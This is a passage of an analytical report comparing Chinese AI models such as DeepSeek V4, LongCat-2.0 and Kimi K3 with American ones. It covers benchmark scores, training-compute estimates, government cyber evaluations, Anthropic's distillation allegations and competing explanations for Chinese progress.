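| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, July update | 2.5 × 10^24 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April preview | 9.7 × 10^24 | 44 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 33.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.2 × 10^25 (assumed token count) | 57 |

LongCat-2.0's score is the least certain. LLMBase, a website that relays Artificial Analysis' results, gives 33.5, while Opper, a similar site, gives 19.7. Both list the same coding score, so Artificial Analysis probably changed how it calculates the overall index. Neither site lists the index version. The table uses the higher figure because it makes the gap to the other models smaller.

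K3 took about twice as much compute as LongCat-2.0 but scored more than 23 points higher. Compute cannot explain most of that difference, because V4-Pro took slightly less than LongCat-2.0 and still beat it by about ten points. V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0 are also similar in total parameters, active parameters and amount of training text. An analyst who estimated LongCat-2.0's compute by comparing its score with those of DeepSeek's models would conclude that it took less than V4-Flash, or under a quarter of the amount Meituan's published figures imply. Meituan may have had poorer data or weaker post-training, or it may have overstated its token count, and the score is consistent with all of these explanations.

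V4-Flash improved by ten points between its April preview and its July version. DeepSeek said the architecture was the same and the gains came entirely from post-training, according to Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Flash Model as China's AI Race Intensifies* (2026). In DeepSeek's own results, which appear in NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026), the update beat the V4-Pro preview on all nine tests listed. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, V4-Flash rose from 7.3% to 54.4%, while the V4-Pro preview scored 12.8%. DeepSeek chose these tests and two of them are its own, but Artificial Analysis also ranked the update above V4-Pro, as *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reported.

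DeepSeek did not explain what it changed or how much compute the new post-training took. It could have taken a lot, but probably not enough to bring V4-Flash's total training compute up to V4-Pro's. If generating a token and then training on it takes eight operations per active parameter, closing the gap would take about 69 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V4-Flash processed in pre-training.

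A larger model still does better than a smaller one when the developer puts the same effort into both. By mid-August an updated V4-Pro scored 53, judging by figures in Willison (2026). That is three points above V4-Flash, but the real lead may be smaller because other models' scores had also risen by a point or two since the end of July.

In the same post by Willison, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored one point lower than the updated V4-Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. But the gap in total parameters exaggerates the gap in compute. If the Qwen model uses all of its weights for every token and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3 was, its pre-training took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 60% of V4-Pro's.

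### Which tests, and who chose them

Developers publish the tests their models do well on. LongCat-2.0 looks much stronger in Meituan's launch material than on the Intelligence Index. It beat GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on two software engineering tests, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*.

Moonshot reported K3's results on 35 tests, 24 of which covered vision or agentic work (multi-step tasks with tools). K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) pointed out that the list had no tests of long documents, cybersecurity, biology or advanced mathematics.

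Independent indexes also give different results. scaling01 calculated that K3 was about 1.5 months behind the best American models on the Intelligence Index, but 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, which gives more weight to difficult tests. The second figure was based on preliminary results.

DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro level with American models released two months earlier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI, 2026). CAISI belongs to a government that wants its export controls to look effective, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's score on one public test.

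| Test | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Software, public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Software, private test (PortBench) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles, mostly private (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | | 63% | 79% |
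| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4-Pro was five points behind Opus 4.6 on the public software test and 16 behind on the private one. The wider gap on the private test could mean that DeepSeek trained for the public one, or it could mean that the private test is harder and therefore better at separating strong models from weaker ones. The second explanation is plausible because GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, shows almost the same pattern.

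CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also tested K3's hacking skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The best American models reached 28.5, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached 11. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so with about 20 of them. K3 could be closer to the American models in fields other than cybersecurity.

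Any estimate of compute therefore depends on the choice of test. If compute alone determined scores and grew 4.8-fold a year (Epoch AI's figure for leading models outside China), a lag of 1.5 months would mean that the leading model used 1.2 times as much compute as the lagging one. A lag of 5.3 months would mean it used twice as much, and a lag of eight months nearly three times as much.

Those ratios are far smaller than the gap in computing budgets, where Anthropic has more than ten times as much as MiniMax or Z.ai. The comparison is imperfect because a company's computing budget is not the same as the compute used in a final training run, and DeepSeek and Moonshot may have more compute than MiniMax and Z.ai. Still, Chinese models perform better than one would expect from such budgets, and people disagree about why.

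### What Anthropic reported about distillation

One possible reason is that Chinese developers learn from American models. Of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic had complained of, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies through internet addresses, account details and the timing of requests. Some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic did not publish its logs, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Some of the exchanges may have been ordinary work, because many Chinese AI engineers write code with Claude despite the ban on its use in China. Anthropic said the volume and repetition of the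 requests set them apart from normal use.

The three companies do not appear to have publicly answered the February accusation. The most detailed replies came from other researchers, who mostly accepted that distillation happens but doubted that it explains much.

Nathan Lambert, who helped develop Olmo 3, estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. That could noticeably improve a model's post-training, since one of Olmo 3's main post-training datasets had 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's share may also matter, though Lambert thought it would make a negligible difference. At his figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek got 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, and it had needed only about 4 billion to distil R1 into a set of smaller models.

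Those smaller models are the best public evidence of what distillation can do. DeepSeek made them by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers.

| Model | Active parameters (billion) | Mathematics (MATH) | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 83.9% | 33.8% |

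The 7-billion-parameter student model almost matched R1 in mathematics but was far behind in science. Epoch AI calculated that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach the student's score several-fold on the science test and more than a hundredfold on the mathematics test. It guessed that the reduction across a broad range of skills is several-fold and probably less than tenfold. An analyst who looked only at mathematics scores could therefore greatly overestimate a distilled model's compute.

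### Why distillation has limits

Distilled answers mainly help at the start of post-training, when a model first learns what good reasoning looks like. After that, much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model has to learn from its own attempts. Copying another model's attempts cannot replace this. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that developers can even skip the copied examples. DeepSeek did so with an early version of R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently. Beren also compares Chinese distillation with the American practice of paying human experts to write solutions, and thinks Chinese companies could switch to experts if they had to. Beren works at Zyphra, a company that uses distillation itself.

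Lambert later argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows. A stronger model is also not always a better teacher, since researchers often find that a smaller model's answers are easier to learn from. Lambert thought Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, because Fable 5 had come out only 37 days before K3.

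Anthropic can see how many answers a company collected, but not how much those answers improved the company's model. Lambert and Beren know from experience how such data affects training, but they don't know what MiniMax or Moonshot did with it. Epoch AI's several-fold saving is a reasonable middle estimate, though it is based on only a handful of examples.

### The teacher's compute

A compute estimate for a distilled model leaves out everything that went into its teacher. Suppose MiniMax collected 130 billion tokens from Claude and used them to train a model with 32 billion active parameters, the same number as K2. By the usual formula, this training would take 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of K2's pre-training compute. A hundred H100s could do it in less than nine days. The student would benefit from Anthropic's work on Claude, but its compute total would rise by less than 1%.

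An estimate of how many chips MiniMax needed can leave out the compute used to train the teacher model, Claude, but that compute matters a great deal to whether MiniMax could have built the same model if Claude had not existed.

Anthropic and Lambert draw opposite conclusions about chips from this. Anthropic says large-scale distillation still requires advanced chips, so export controls limit it. Lambert sees distillation as a way around a chip shortage, because buying access to a banned model is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of GPUs. The arithmetic supports Lambert's view of the copying itself, but Anthropic's argument is stronger for the reinforcement learning that follows.

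### Four readings of Chinese progress

**Efficient methods.** Moonshot credits efficient methods for its progress, but not them alone. K3's technical report argues that open-model developers had neglected larger pre-training, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. The V4-Flash update is good evidence that methods can matter more than pre-training compute, and DeepSeek and Moonshot publish enough about their architectures for others to test them. But American companies can read the same papers, and Epoch AI doubts that companies with little compute find new methods faster than those with a lot, because testing ideas also takes compute.

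**Learning from American models.** Anthropic and Michael Kratsios say Chinese developers distill American models, and Anthropic's account records are the best evidence for this. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the testing company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges this view because it had ranked above the American models on Arena's coding leaderboard. That is a fair point against the idea that Chinese developers only copy, but it doesn't rule out distillation, because a model distilled from another can surpass it in one area with further training.

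Developers may have used more controlled chips than they admit. A US official's statements to Reuters about DeepSeek support this, as do DePue's fingerprints. But the fingerprints do not show that the number of chips was large, and DePue estimated only a few thousand for K3. V4-Pro's published size and token count determine its pre-training compute. Unless DeepSeek misreported the tokens, any extra chips must have gone into experiments, post-training or repeated work.

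One view is that Chinese models are further behind than their headline scores suggest, which would leave less to explain. CAISI's results are the best evidence for this. scaling01 adds that public comparisons leave out models that American companies have not released. For example, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has said that the gap between the two countries may be "actually widening".

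Researchers at other Chinese companies also report a shortage of chips. Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese developers with a group in spring 2026 and reported in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that all of them felt limited by a lack of Nvidia chips. Another member of the group warned in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that their hosts were trying to make a good impression. Admitting to a shortage is unlikely to help with that, so the statements are more believable, but a company with undeclared chips would also have reason to say it had too few. Moonshot paused new K3 subscriptions for lack of compute, which is harder to fake because it cost the company sales. The pause shows a shortage of chips for serving customers, but Moonshot could still have had enough for training.

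### What would separate them

These readings are compatible, and each may be partly true of the same model. They do make different predictions.

| Reading | Prediction about compute | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient methods | Low, as the published figures suggest | Other developers adopt the methods and get similar savings | Independent training runs find little saving |
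| Learning from American models | Low for the student, with the teacher's left out | Progress slows when American companies block access | Chinese models lead in skills that no available teacher has |
| More controlled chips | Higher than disclosed, mostly outside the final run | Leases or invoices too large for the stated training | Complete records that show only a small cluster |
| A larger gap | Low, with no special explanation needed | Scores fall on new private tests | Chinese models do equally well on such tests |

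New private tests would be the easiest of these to arrange because they don't need the developers' cooperation. They would show how large the real gap is, but not why it is that size.

Blocking access to American models would more directly test how much distillation matters. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts only a temporary setback, felt most by independent start-ups. The effect should be larger if Anthropic is right that Chinese progress depends on distillation "in significant part". But the United States tightened its rules on renting chips in November 2026, when American AI companies were already trying to close the accounts used for distillation, so either could plausibly explain a slowdown in Chinese progress in 2027. The timing might help show which was responsible. Losing access to American models should first affect updates that depend on post-training,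 like V4-Flash's, while losing rented clusters should delay the next large pre-trained model.
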